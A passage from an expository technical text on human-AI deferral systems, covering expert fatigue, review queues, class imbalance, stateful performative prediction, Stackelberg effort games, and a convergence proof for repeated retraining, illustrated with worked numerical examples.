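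A learned schedule of an expert's accuracy over time carries over to a new deferral policy only if the drift depends on time rather than on the policy. The annotators in the replay had labelled all of their images, and annotator 454's accuracy falls sharply after step 30 of 50. If labelling tired this annotator, a system that deferred only half of the images would postpone the fall until about step 60, after the sequence has ended. EDA-L2D would still withhold images from step 30 onwards, even though the annotator would not yet be tired. The replay can't reveal this mistake because its recorded answers come from an annotator who labelled every image.

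The deferral rule would also be wrong. Suppose we apply the optimal rule for a drifting expert to the FALCON expert above, with her accuracy at each step known exactly. Early in the session she is right about 97% of the time, so the rule sends her nearly everything, including cases the model would get right 95% of the time. She tires early and ends up with about 67% of the cases. The team is right on about 87%, slightly worse than under the stable policy that ignored time. The best policy keeps the same confidence threshold all session, even though her accuracy falls, because a case at nine o'clock tires her as much as one at eleven.

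Mou and colleagues point out that a system that rarely defers can't detect when the expert recovers, since it sees her answers only on deferred cases. They suggest deferring occasionally to check. If her workload is what tires her, the problem is worse, because deferring less lets her recover but also keeps the system from detecting it. To separate the effect of workload from that of time of day, a hospital would have to vary the share of cases deferred while holding the time of day fixed.

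### Queues

Some deferral systems limit experts' workload but assume that it doesn't affect their accuracy. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, give each fraud analyst a maximum number of cases, then search for the assignment with the lowest expected cost of errors. With teams of nine synthetic analysts, their method reduced that cost by 8.4% on average. An analyst in this model is equally accurate on her first case and on the last one before her limit, so the assignments don't account for any fatigue before she reaches it.

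Workload can also reduce the value of a deferral even when the expert never makes a mistake. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, cite 2023 figures from Facebook of 60 billion posts a month and about 15,000 reviewers, or four million posts a month per reviewer. In their model, the AI first decides whether to keep or remove a post and may then add it to a queue for human review. A reviewer sees exactly how harmful the post is and reverses the AI's decision if it was wrong. Until then, a harmful post stays up or a harmless one stays down, and the loss grows with every period.

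Lykouris and Weng's policy weighs this delay against the risk of leaving the decision to the AI. Suppose that posts of type $k$ matter for $\ell_k$ periods, and that the AI's better guess, keep or remove, has an expected loss of $r_k$ per period. Without a review, the expected loss is $r_k\ell_k$. The policy sends the post for review if this loss, multiplied by a weight, exceeds the number of posts of the same type already waiting. The same post may therefore go to a reviewer on a quiet morning but not on a busy evening. Lykouris and Weng prove that relying only on the AI, or sending everything to reviewers, can lead to an excess loss at least proportional to the longest lifetime of a post, compared with a benchmark that respects the reviewers' capacity. Under their policy, the excess loss grows only with the square root of that lifetime.

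A review that comes too late has the same effect as a wrong answer, so delay lowers a team's effective accuracy. Take the simplest textbook queue, in which posts arrive at random and a team can review 100 an hour on average. If the system defers 50 posts an hour, a post spends an average of 1.2 minutes waiting and being reviewed. At 90 posts an hour the average is six minutes, and at 99 it is an hour. If a post does its harm evenly over two hours, reviews at these three rates prevent about 99%, 95% and 57% of the harm.

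This response is almost flat until the reviewers are near capacity, and then it drops steeply. Developers who measured it at 50 and 90 posts an hour would see little reason to worry about 99. Queue length is much easier to observe than a reviewer's fatigue, so the deferral policy can react to congestion within minutes, without a refit. In Lykouris and Weng's model, reviewers remain perfectly accurate under any load, so the model doesn't cover reviewers who hurry when the queue is long.

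### When most deferred cases belong to one class

Pesenti and colleagues studied what happens when the deferred cases mostly belong to one class. They first showed that deferral algorithms can produce this imbalance. A model tends to be less sure about a class it has rarely seen, so it defers a large part of that class. In a task to spot collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, the rarer class made up 3.2% of the training images. Three standard algorithms, each set to defer 10% of all cases, deferred between 38% and 48% of that class. With galaxy photographs, Pesenti and colleagues made one class scarce in the training data. Under two of the three algorithms, its share of the deferred cases rose from about half to about 90%.

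The researchers then asked 226 people, recruited online, to each classify 150 galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. The images were half smooth for one group, 90% smooth for another, and 10% smooth for the third. All three groups saw images from the same two pools, so differences in difficulty can't explain differences between the groups. Participants got no feedback.

On smooth galaxies, the balanced group was right 72% of the time, compared with 62% for the group that saw mostly smooth images and 79% for the group that saw few. The pattern was reversed for non-smooth galaxies. The two unbalanced groups each did worse on the class they saw most, and this lowered their accuracy over the full 150 images to 65% and 66%, compared with 75% for the balanced group.

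However, the groups did not differ significantly when the two classes had equal weight in the analysis. Participants with lopsided sets could apparently tell smooth galaxies from non-smooth ones about as well as the others, but they gave the rarer answer too often. Pesenti and colleagues suggest an explanation from research on multiple-choice exams, where students who have ticked the same option several times in a row begin to doubt themselves and switch. In the lopsided groups, the longer a participant's run of identical answers, the more likely the next switch was to be wrong. The balanced group showed no such pattern. This analysis was exploratory, and the experiment was not designed to test the explanation. Fatigue is an unlikely cause, since accuracy stayed level from the first block of 50 images to the last.

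A model of a reacting expert therefore has to include the case mix as well as the deferral share. Two policies can both defer 10% of cases and still get different accuracy from the same person on the same image. Suppose a model classifies 67% of smooth galaxies correctly. People who see a balanced set get 72% of them right, so the model should defer smooth galaxies to them. But if it defers so many that smooth galaxies make up 90% of the set, people's accuracy on them falls to 62%, and a refit would give the smooth galaxies back to the model. This is the same loop that workload causes, but it can occur even if the total number of deferred cases never changes.

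Radiologists may not respond in the same way, because they know that most mammograms are normal and so have little reason to expect a balanced set. Pesenti and colleagues also describe a well-documented effect in the opposite direction, in which people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Other researchers have found this effect in simulated airport screening with trained staff and in real mammographic screening. A policy that concentrates cancers in the deferred set might therefore help a radiologist find them, whereas the online participants did worse on the kind of case the policy concentrated.

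### Experts who carry a history

Because FALCON's counter returns to zero overnight, developers who refit the policy every quarter can average over the sessions. The same deferral share will then give the same average accuracy, whatever the policy was last year. In that case the basic theory's memoryless distribution map is good enough, but not if exhaustion or lost skill lasts longer than the time between refits.

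Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020), in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, extended the theory to such cases. They replaced the distribution map $D(\theta)$ with a transition map, which takes both the new model and the last distribution:

$$d_t=\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t).$$

One of their examples describes a population that adjusts gradually. In each round the data move a fraction $\delta$ of the way towards the distribution that the current model would eventually produce:

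$$\mathrm{Tr}(d_{t-1};\theta_t)=(1-\delta)\,d_{t-1}+\delta\,D(\theta_t).$$

With $\delta=1$ the past has no influence, and the basic theory returns.

Gradual adjustment can make a bad policy look good for a while. Suppose that the accuracy of the expert in the worked example, which was $0.95-0.3q$ at share $q$, now moves only 30% of the way towards that level each quarter. As before, the developers measure 95% in an annotation study and defer 90% of cases. In the first quarter the expert is still right on 87% of the deferred cases and the team is right on 88% of all cases. The model achieves only 75% alone, so the policy would look like an improvement in a three-month pilot. If the developers leave it in place, team accuracy falls to 83% in the second quarter and 77% in the fourth. By the sixth it is below 75%, and it eventually settles at 71%.

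Brown and colleagues therefore judge a model by its long-run loss, which is the loss after the data have settled under that model. The optimal model has the lowest long-run loss. They also replace the stable model with a stable pair, made up of a distribution and a model. A pair is stable if the model is the best one for the distribution and keeping the model in use leaves the distribution unchanged.

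Their main theorem gives a condition under which repeated risk minimization reaches such a pair. The transition map must not react too strongly to either of its inputs:

$$W_1\big(\mathrm{Tr}(d;\theta),\mathrm{Tr}(d';\theta')\big)\le\varepsilon\,W_1(d,d')+\varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2.$$

Let $\gamma$ be the strength with which the loss curves upward, as before, and let $\beta$ limit how fast its gradient changes with the model and the data. If

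$$\varepsilon\Big(1+\frac{\beta}{\gamma}\Big)<1,$$

there is exactly one stable pair, and retraining approaches it at a geometric rate from any starting point. Without memory, $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma<1$ is enough.

Brown and colleagues use a small example to show why memory requires a stricter condition. The model predicts a single number $\theta$ under squared loss, so $\beta=\gamma$ and each refit copies the last outcome. The next outcome is $1+\varepsilon d+\varepsilon\theta$, where $d$ is the last one. With $\varepsilon=0.6$, the outcome settles if the developers leave any one model in place, because its distance from the resting point is multiplied by 0.6 each round. If they refit every round, the last outcome enters twice, once directly and once through the model that copied it, so each step is 1.2 times as large as the one before and retraining never settles.

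However, the theorem covers few slow-moving experts. It uses the same $\varepsilon$ for both inputs, and an expert who moves a fraction $\delta$ of the way each round keeps $1-\delta$ of her past, so $\varepsilon$ is at least $1-\delta$. Since $\beta$ can't be smaller than $\gamma$, the condition requires $\varepsilon$ below one half, and so $\delta$ above one half. The expert who moves 30% of the way each quarter fails this condition. Yet refitting her policy every quarter still converges to the same stable policy as before, and each refit roughly halves the remaining distance, so failing the condition isn't evidence that retraining will fail. Brown and colleagues also study a population of groups that react with different delays. Their general theorem doesn't apply to it, but they prove separately that retraining converges under the same condition as in the memoryless theory.

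The bound on how far a stable model can be from an optimal one grows from $2L\varepsilon/\gamma$ in the basic theory to $2L\varepsilon/(\gamma(1-\varepsilon))$ with memory. For a population that forgets slowly, $\varepsilon$ is close to one and the bound is too large to tell us much.

In an earlier workshop version of the paper, Brown and colleagues simulated loan applicants who change their features to suit the bank's model. Retraining settled quickly when the applicants reacted weakly. When they reacted strongly and with memory, retraining cycled periodically, which had not happened in the simulation without memory.

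Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the stateful problem as a Markov decision process in which the state is the current data distribution and the action is the model to deploy. FALCON has the same structure on a shorter timescale, with the counter as the state and a decision on every case. But FALCON's developers wrote the fatigue curve themselves, so they could train the system on as many simulated sessions as they needed. A hospital that changes its policy four times a year gets four observations of how its radiologists respond. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) drops the fixed transition map and lets the data depend in any way on the whole history of deployed models. It calls a sequence of models stable if no single fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data the sequence produced.

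Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an institution has no clear way to verify that a fixed transition map exists or to measure how sensitive it is. They recommend reading their guarantees as a conditional claim that ordinary retraining is sensible if people don't react too strongly to the current model or to the past.

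## Experts who choose their effort

A radiologist can decide whether to look up a patient's history before reading the film, though she can't help getting tired. A deferral policy affects this choice by changing how burdensome the extra work is and how much she gains from it. In the resulting Stackelberg game, the developers lead by deploying a policy with deferral share $q$. The expert follows with her best response, an effort $e$ that runs from 0 (guessing) to 1 (full attention).

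### Two solutions to the same game

Let $L(q,e)$ be the team's error rate, and let $e^*(q)$ be the effort that serves the expert best at share $q$. Developers who can predict her response choose

$$q_S=\arg\min_q\ L\big(q,e^*(q)\big).$$

If the expert always best-responds, the data that arise under a policy $q$ are her answers at effort $e^*(q)$, so the policy's performative risk is $L(q,e^*(q))$. The Stackelberg solution minimizes this risk and is therefore the performatively optimal policy. *Who Leads and Who Follows in Strategic Classification?* (Zrnic, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2021) calls the same quantity the decision-maker's Stackelberg risk.

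A refit takes the effort in the latest data as given, so it leaves a policy unchanged only if

$$q_N=\arg\min_q\ L(q,e_N)\quad\text{and}\quad e_N=e^*(q_N).$$

At a stable policy, each side is best-responding to the other, which game theorists call a Nash equilibrium. The developers do at least as well at the Stackelberg solution, because they could commit to the stable share and get the stable result.

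### An expert with a limited amount of effort

Take the model from the earlier worked example, whose confidence is spread evenly between 50% and 100%. Developers who measure the expert's accuracy as $\hat a$ still defer a share of $2\hat a-1$. This time her accuracy is $0.5+0.45e$, so she is right half the time without effort and 95% of the time with full effort. (The numbers are again invented.) She values each correct answer at $w$, and effort becomes more costly the more of it she has already made:

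$$U(q,e)=w\,q\,(0.5+0.45e)-\frac{k}{2}(qe)^2.$$

The product $qe$ is her total effort. Setting the derivative with respect to $e$ to zero gives $0.45wq=kq^2e$, or $qe=0.45w/k$. Suppose this ratio is 0.3. Since $e$ can't exceed 1,

$$e^*(q)=\min\left(1,\ \frac{0.3}{q}\right).$$

The expert has enough effort to give 30% of all cases her full attention. If the policy sends her more, she spends the same total effort but less on each case. This result depends on the form of the cost function. If the cost of each case were $(k/2)e^2$ regardless of how many others she handled, $q$ would cancel out of her choice of effort and the fixed-expert assumption would be correct.

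Developers who observe effort $e$ measure an expert accuracy of $0.5+0.45e$ and defer a fraction $q=0.9e$ of cases. Combining this with $e=0.3/q$ gives $q^2=0.27$, so the stable policy defers 52.0% of cases. The expert is right on 76.0% of the deferred cases, and the team is right on 81.8% of all cases.

The Stackelberg solution follows from team accuracy on either side of 30%:

$$T(q)=\begin{cases}0.75+0.45q-q^2/4 & \text{if } q\le 0.3,\\ 0.885-q^2/4 & \text{if } q>0.3.\end{cases}$$

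Up to a deferral share of 30%, the expert gives every additional case her full attention, and deferring it helps. Past 30%, she has to take attention from her other cases to handle an additional one, so her total number of correct answers rises on average only as much as it would from a coin flip. The model would have done better on that case. The best share is therefore exactly 30%, where the expert is right on 95% of her cases and the team is right on 86.3% of all cases.

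Doubling $w$ doubles her total effort to 0.6, and the same steps give the lower half of the table.

| Value of a correct answer | Policy | Deferral share | Effort per case | Expert's accuracy | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $w$ | Stable | 52.0% | 0.58 | 76.0% | 81.8% |
| $w$ | Stackelberg | 30.0% | 1.00 | 95.0% | 86.3% |
| $2w$ | Stable | 73.5% | 0.82 | 86.7% | 88.5% |
| $2w$ | Stackelberg | 60.0% | 1.00 | 95.0% | 93.0% |

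Stronger motivation raises accuracy under both policies but leaves the gap between them at 4.5 points. The gap closes only when $w$ triples. She can then give full attention to 90% of cases, and both policies defer exactly that share.

If $w$ is a bonus, raising it is also expensive. Doubling it takes the stable policy from 81.8% to 88.5% but more than triples the hospital's total payout, because the expert also gives more correct answers. Switching to the Stackelberg policy at the old bonus reaches 86.3% and cuts the payout by 28%. However, the expert's income then falls by 28% while her total effort stays the same, so she has a reason to resist the policy that is best for the team.

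As in the earlier example, the developers might also undo it themselves. A refit would raise the share to 90% and lower team accuracy to 68.3%, and the next refit would return the share to 30%.

### When the AI might decide anyway

Economists have mostly studied another reason for experts to work less, which is that the AI may decide the case regardless of their effort. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, consider an employer who must pick one of several projects without knowing which is which. An AI finds the employer's favourite with probability $E$. A human agent finds her own favourite with probability $e$, her effort. If only one of them succeeds, that choice goes ahead, and if both succeed, the choice of the one with decision authority goes ahead. The agent gets $b$ from her own favourite but only $\beta b$ from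 the AI's choice, where $\beta \le 1$.

If the AI has authority, her effort matters only when the AI fails, so the marginal value of effort to her is $(1-E)b$. If she has authority, it is $(1-E\beta)b$, because success also lets her replace the AI's choice with one she prefers. With $b=1$ and a disutility of effort of $e^2/2$, she chooses effort equal to these expressions. If the AI succeeds 60% of the time ($E=0.6$) and $\beta=0.5$, she chooses 0.4 under AI authority and 0.7 under her own. Giving her the final say therefore increases her effort, but she sometimes chooses her favourite project instead of the employer's.

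A better AI reduces her effort under either arrangement, and the loss can outweigh the improvement. Suppose the AI has authority and the agent's favourite is worth 80% as much to the employer as the employer's own. The employer's expected payoff, as a fraction of the best possible, is

$$E+0.8(1-E)^2.$$

Without AI this is 0.80. With an AI that succeeds 37.5% of the time it is 0.69, and the AI has to succeed 75% of the time before the employer is better off than without one. Athey and colleagues conclude that an employer may sensibly choose a less reliable AI than the technology allows. Where the human keeps authority, the employer may even choose an AI biased against the human's interests, so that she works harder to avoid its recommendations. Both strategies make sense only if her effort responds strongly to the AI's quality.

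Deferral removes part of this problem. The agent in the model works before anyone knows whether the AI has found an answer, so some of her effort is wasted. A radiologist receives a film only after the AI has deferred it, and nobody else will decide it. In the example above, a better AI would even raise her effort per case, since developers would defer fewer cases to her. The temptation to work less returns if the system shows her the AI's prediction with the film.

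Experimental results differ on how strong that temptation is. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each and gave a random subset of them algorithmic recommendations. According to Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, the more precise recommendations in that experiment reduced effort by nearly 40%, and overall accuracy was higher with a less precise AI.

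Agarwal and colleagues found a much smaller effect in their own experiment. They recruited people online to judge whether statements from Wikipedia were true. Each correct answer earned 35 cents, and more accurate assessments improved a participant's odds in a $20 lottery. Participants could search the web. The AI was GPT-4o without internet access, and the researchers had calibrated its scores, so about 70% of statements with a score of 0.7 were true. In the main test, each participant judged 40 statements, eight under each of five policies, which produced 80,000 judgements in total.

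When participants saw the AI's score, they spent 44.6 seconds on a statement instead of 48.3. They consulted outside sources for 63% of statements instead of 69%, and clicked the search link for 37% instead of 42%. The paper reports a fall of 9% to 11%, though the drop in time is closer to 8%. Most of the reduction came on statements where the AI was confident.

The drop in effort barely changed how often participants would have been right using only their own information, without the AI's score. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that this accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points overall, which is indistinguishable from zero, and by 2.7 points on statements the AI rated as probably false. In the worked example, a 10% cut in effort at the stable policy lowers the expert's accuracy by 2.6 points on every kind of case. Either the last few seconds spent on a statement contribute little, or people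 drop the least useful checks first.

Withholding the AI's score from participants didn't help, because crowd-out was weak. The best policy let the AI decide when its score was below 0.33 or above 0.69, and left the other statements to participants, who saw the score. It reached 74.9% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for the AI alone and 72.3% when participants decided every case with the score in view. Hiding the score on the deferred statements lowered accuracy only slightly, to 74.7%.

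The experiment doesn't test the response $e^*(q)$. Every participant judged eight statements under each policy, whatever share of statements that policy automated, so nobody's workload changed. The method doesn't account for workload either. It predicts accuracy from a function $V(x)$, the chance that a person is right after seeing score $x$, and assumes this function is the same under every policy. A person's effort can therefore depend on the score in front of her, but not on how many other cases she has. Agarwal and colleagues use the same function to estimate what would happen with GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model with web access. The share of statements sent to people falls from 45.5% to 13.9%. If effort per case depends on workload, the assumption would matter most for a change that large.

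### Experts who want a different outcome

Even a diligent expert may not share the developers' goals. Xu (2024), in *Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions*, uses the example of child protection in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where an algorithm scores reports of maltreatment. Reports above certain thresholds go forward automatically, and a social worker decides the rest using the score and other available information. The worker has information that the algorithm lacks, but may investigate too rarely because investigating is a burden to him.

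Suppose the agency wants an investigation whenever the risk exceeds 30%, but the worker investigates only above 50%, so they disagree about cases in between. The algorithm rates a report at 40%. If the worker's information will move the rating to either 20% or 60%, the agency should delegate, because they agree on what to do at both ratings. If it will move the rating to either 35% or 60%, the agency should investigate without asking him, because he would drop the case at 35%. Xu proves that delegating to an agent is strictly worthwhile only when the agent's information can move the estimate past the whole range of disagreement in both directions. Requiring a human in the loop for every report would therefore lead to worse decisions on reports of the second kind.

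The usual objective in learning to defer doesn't capture this conflict, because a cutoff of 50% minimizes the number of errors, and the worker would count as ideal under a system scored on its error rate. Xu's agent also has a fixed amount of information, whereas the expert in the worked example decides how much to gather, so Xu's model shows the harm from misaligned goals when effort isn't a factor.

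### Who moves first

So far the developers have committed first and the expert has responded. Zrnic and colleagues argue that the order depends on which side adapts more slowly. If a spam filter stays in place for months, spammers fit their emails to it. If the filter retrains every few hours and spammers change tactics once a week, the filter adjusts to each tactic before the next one arrives. The spammers then do best to plan for the filter's reaction, which makes them the leaders. Zrnic and colleagues also cite ride-hailing drivers who logged off together to trigger surge pricing and came back once fares had risen.

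They prove, under technical conditions, that a slow decision-maker can reach its own Stackelberg solution, while a fast one ends up at the solution where the other side leads. Being slow isn't enough, though. The slow decision-maker in their theorem also deploys slightly varied models, waits for people to adapt to each one, and moves towards the variants with lower losses after that adaptation. A hospital that refits every quarter while its radiologists adjust within days is slow enough to lead, but ordinary refits can still settle only on the stable policy.

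A decision-maker can do better by following than by leading. In one of Zrnic and colleagues' examples, a decision-maker fits a linear regression and people shift their features to get a higher predicted score. Suppose they can shift by up to 2 units, and the true coefficients have length 1. When the decision-maker leads, its loss beyond unavoidable noise is 0.40, and people raise their scores by 0.40. When the people lead, that loss falls to 0.25 and they raise their scores by 0.50, so both sides are better off. People who lead shift their features by only 1 unit, because a larger shift would make the next regression give those features less weight.

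Something similar happens in the worked example, although Zrnic and colleagues don't study effort. Suppose the developers refit so often that the share always matches the expert's current accuracy. She then knows that effort $e$ brings her a share of $0.9e$, so her best choice is $e\approx0.76$. The policy defers 68.4% of cases, she is right on 84.2% of them, and the team is right on 86.7% of all cases. Compared with the developers' Stackelberg policy, this is slightly better for the team and much better for her. She works harder than the current caseload justifies because a good record brings more cases, and she earns a bonus on each correct answer.

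A salaried expert may have the opposite incentive. Suppose she values every correct team decision at $w$, whoever makes it, and gains nothing from having more cases herself. Her effort affects the team's accuracy only through her own answers, so at any given share she chooses the same effort as before, and nothing changes if the developers lead. If she leads, better work brings her more cases, and her only reward is the improvement in team accuracy. She cuts her effort to 0.41, the share drops to 36.7%, and team accuracy falls to 78.4%, below its level under the stable policy. Frequent refitting could therefore help or harm the same hospital, depending on how it pays its radiologists.

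Private effort costs make the order matter so much. In *Designing Algorithmic Delegates*, Greenwood, Levy and colleagues (2025) study the reverse arrangement, in which a person decides which cases to hand to a machine and the two share an objective. The designer of a flight-booking agent might notice that customers never use it for business trips, and redesign it to do better on personal travel. That may change when customers use it, which prompts another redesign. Each step improves the same measure of team performance, so the process settles at a design that small changes can't improve, though a very different design might still be better.

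### Experts who mislead the developers

Developers rarely know how burdensome an expert finds effort. They have to infer it from the expert's behavior, and the expert can exploit that. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (Birmpas, Gan and colleagues, 2020) gives a small example. The leader chooses a probability $x$ of playing her first action. The follower then picks column 1, which gives him a payoff of $1-x$, or column 2, which always gives him 0.1. The leader gets 1 only when she plays her first action and he picks column 1. If she knows his payoffs, she sets $x=0.9$, the highest value at which he still picks column 1. Her expected payoff is then 0.9 and his is 0.1.

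Now suppose he behaves as if his payoff from column 2 were 1. He picks it whenever $x$ is above zero, and the leader learns that no positive $x$ earns her anything. She may as well set $x=0$, and he then picks column 1 and gets 1. Birmpas and colleagues prove that a follower can always compute the best false payoffs efficiently. If the leader sees only his responses, he can steer her to any outcome that gives her at least what she could guarantee herself against a follower trying to minimize her payoff.

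That condition also shows how much the expert in the worked example could gain. Birmpas and colleagues' theorems cover games with finitely many actions, but the same threat works here. If the expert only guesses, the developers do best by leaving every case to the model, which is right 75% of the time. So she guesses at every deferral share except 100%, where she works just hard enough to be right 75% of the time. The developers then can't do better than deferring every case to her. Her payoff is more than twice what she gets under the Stackelberg policy, and the team does no better than the model alone. She would have to guess on real patients throughout the trials, which few doctors would do and colleagues would probably notice. A milder version, such as working slowly during the pilot, would be harder to detect.

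Repeated interaction doesn't necessarily reveal the follower's payoffs to the leader. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, consider a leader who knows only that the follower has no regret in the long run, meaning that he does about as well on average as he would have with the best single action. They construct two games that differ only in the follower's payoffs. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret follower leaves her short of the Stackelberg payoff by a constant amount per round in one of the two games. If she also knows something about how he updates his behaviour, she can do better by first estimating his payoffs and then committing to a policy that allows for errors in the estimate.

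An honest expert who shares the developers' goals can also keep them from learning. *Online Learning in Stackelberg Games with an Omniscient Follower* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) describes a self-driving car that changes lanes aggressively while the people around it brake to avoid a crash. The car records no collision, so the dangerous manoeuvre looks as good as a safe one. Zhao and colleagues call this the "curse of expertise" and prove that in the worst case the number of rounds the leader, here the car, needs to learn grows exponentially with the number of unknowns. Radiologists who stay late to cope with a badly chosen policy would hide its faults in the same way. In other games in the paper, the leader learns much faster when it sees the follower's action as well as the result, which is a reason to record reading times along with diagnoses.

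### Do experts best-respond?

An expert can best-respond only if she knows what her effort achieves. Agarwal and colleagues found that their participants often didn't. Of the statements participants called definitely false, 29% were true, and those who had checked no outside source were the most overconfident. Someone who is already sure sees little point in checking, so she may put in less effort than is best for her, even when the pay is right. Professionals may differ. An earlier study by Agarwal and other colleagues found that radiologists gave too little weight to the AI's predictions, but it did not find them overconfident in their own.

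Experts may also be motivated by something other than money. In Sühr, Samadi and Farronato's experiment, bonuses had no effect. Such experts could still respond to workload. A radiologist who ignores bonuses but cares about her patients still has limited energy, and $w$ can represent her concern for patients as well as pay.

Habit is a more serious problem for the model. Suppose the developers move from the stable policy to the Stackelberg policy, cutting the share from 52% to 30%, but the expert keeps working at her usual pace. Her accuracy stays at 76.0% and the team's falls from 81.8% to 80.5%. The change helps only if she makes at least about a fifth of the adjustment the model predicts.

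Professional standards could weaken her response further. Some radiologists may read every film with full attention however many arrive, at least over the range of workloads a hospital would consider. Such an expert is right on 95% of her cases whatever share of cases she receives, so the best policy defers 90% of cases and the team reaches 95.3% accuracy. Developers who wrongly expect her to ration her effort would defer 30%, and the team would reach only 86.3%, a loss of 9 points. The opposite mistake, deferring 90% to an expert who does ration her effort, lowers accuracy by 18 points. The two experts have identical records at a share of 30%, but at 35% the one who rations her effort would be right on 88.6% of her cases and the other on 95%.

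## When retraining settles on a stable policy

In the worked example with the tiring expert, the stable policy defers 56.3% of cases. The developers don't know this number in advance, so they can reach it only by refitting. Each refit sets the next deferral share from the expert's accuracy under the current policy, $a(q_t)=0.95-0.3q_t$:

$$q_{t+1}=2a(q_t)-1=0.9-0.6\,q_t.$$

Suppose they start, as before, from the annotation study that measured 95%.

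| Refits so far | Deferral share | Distance from the stable share | Expert's accuracy in use | Forecast team accuracy | Realised team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90.0% | +33.8 points | 68.0% | 95.3% | 71.0% |
| 1 | 36.0% | −20.3 | 84.2% | 78.2% | 84.1% |
| 2 | 68.4% | +12.2 | 74.5% | 86.7% | 80.0% |
| 3 | 49.0% | −7.3 | 80.3% | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| 4 | 60.6% | +4.4 | 76.8% | 84.2% | 82.1% |
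| 5 | 53.6% | −2.6 | 78.9% | 82.2% | 83.3% |
| Limit | 56.3% | 0 | 78.1% | 82.9% | 82.9% |

When the expert gets 90% of cases, she is overloaded and does badly, so the first refit cuts her share too far, to 36%. She does very well with that load, so the second refit sends her too many cases again. Each refit overshoots the stable share in the opposite direction, leaving a gap 0.6 times as large as the one before. Her share comes within one percentage point of the stable share after seven refits, or almost two years if the hospital refits every quarter.

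The first refit has the highest team accuracy in the table, within about a tenth of a point of the optimum. The developers have no reason to stop there, because in their logs that policy looks like a mistake, as the optimal policy would. Further retraining makes the forecasts come true, but the team ends up less accurate than it was after the first refit.

The factor of 0.6 is the product of two slopes. If the deferral share rises by 10 points, the expert's accuracy falls by 3 points, and the developers then lower the confidence threshold by 3 points. Because the model's confidence ranges only from 50% to 100%, each point of threshold covers 2% of the cases, so the deferral share falls by 6 points.

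Only the first slope describes the expert. If the same expert worked with a model whose confidence was spread evenly from 65% to 90%, each percentage point of confidence would contain 4% of the cases. The factor would then be 1.2, and the swings would grow instead of shrinking. Whether retraining settles therefore depends on how the model's confidence is distributed as well as on how strongly the expert reacts.

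With the original model, the factor for the simulated expert from FALCON is about 0.4 near her stable policy. For the expert who rations a fixed amount of effort, it is exactly 1, and her policy never settles.

### The convergence theorem

Perdomo and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Their theorem covers models with any number of parameters and depends on three constants:

- The sensitivity $\varepsilon$ limits how far the data move per unit of change in the model.
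- The strong-convexity constant $\gamma$ measures how sharply the loss curves upward. On fixed data, a model at distance $d$ from the best one has an average loss at least $\gamma d^2/2$ higher.
- The joint-smoothness constant $\beta$ limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes, per unit of change in either the model or a data point.

If $\varepsilon<\gamma/\beta$, there is exactly one performatively stable model, and repeated risk minimization converges to it from any starting point. Each round multiplies the remaining distance by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, which mathematicians call convergence at a linear rate. To get within $\delta$ of the stable model, it is enough to refit

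$$t\ \ge\ \frac{1}{1-\varepsilon\beta/\gamma}\,\log\frac{\lVert\theta_0-\theta_{PS}\rVert_2}{\delta}$$

times.

Perdomo and colleagues don't discuss deferral, but the constants are easy to find in the worked example. If the developers measure an expert accuracy of $a$, they expect a policy with share $q$ to have the error rate

$$\frac{(1+q)^2}{4}-qa.$$

The gradient with respect to $q$ is $(1+q)/2-a$. It changes by $\tfrac12$ per unit of $q$, so $\gamma=0.5$, and by 1 per unit of $a$, so $\beta=1$. With $\varepsilon=0.3$, the theorem gives a factor of $0.3\times1/0.5=0.6$, which matches the table. The ratio $\beta/\gamma=2$ is how much the policy changes per unit change in measured accuracy.

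The condition $\varepsilon<0.5$ means that the expert must lose fewer than 5 points of accuracy for every 10 points of deferral share. If she barely meets it, retraining converges too slowly to be much use. With a loss of 4.5 points, for example, the factor would be 0.9, and the developers would need 36 refits to bring the share within one point of the stable one. At one refit per quarter, that would take nine years, and both the cases and the expert would change in that time.

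### The proof

Let $\theta$ and $\theta'$ be two models that the developers might deploy, and let $G(\theta)$ and $G(\theta')$ be the refits that would follow. The proof shows that the refits are closer together than the original models. Let $f$ and $f'$ be the average losses on the data produced under $\theta$ and $\theta'$, respectively, and let $d$ be the distance between the refits.

Since $G(\theta)$ minimizes $f$ and $f$ curves upward, $f$ must slope downhill from $G(\theta')$ towards $G(\theta)$. Strong convexity says how steeply:

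$$\big(G(\theta)-G(\theta')\big)^\top\nabla f\big(G(\theta')\big)\le-\gamma d^2.$$

But $G(\theta')$ minimizes the other loss, $f'$, so $f'$ can't slope downhill from there in any direction:

$$\big(G(\theta)-G(\theta')\big)^\top\nabla f'\big(G(\theta')\big)\ge 0.$$

Both inequalities concern the same point and the same direction, so only the data can explain the difference between them. The two datasets are at most $\varepsilon\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2$ apart, and each unit of that distance changes the gradient by at most $\beta$. The slope of $f$ is therefore at most $\varepsilon\beta d\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2$ below the slope of $f'$, which gives

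$$\gamma d^2\le\varepsilon\beta d\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2,\qquad\text{or}\qquad d\le\frac{\varepsilon\beta}{\gamma}\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert_2.$$

In the example, policies with shares of 90% and 36% are 54 percentage points apart. After refitting, their shares are 36% and 68.4%, which are 32.4 points apart, or 0.6 times the original gap.

By the Banach fixed-point theorem, a map that shrinks every distance by a factor below one leaves exactly one point in place. For refitting, that point is the stable model $\theta'$. Since refitting leaves $\theta'$ unchanged, each round brings $\theta$ closer to it by at least the same factor.

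### How far the stable policy is from the best one

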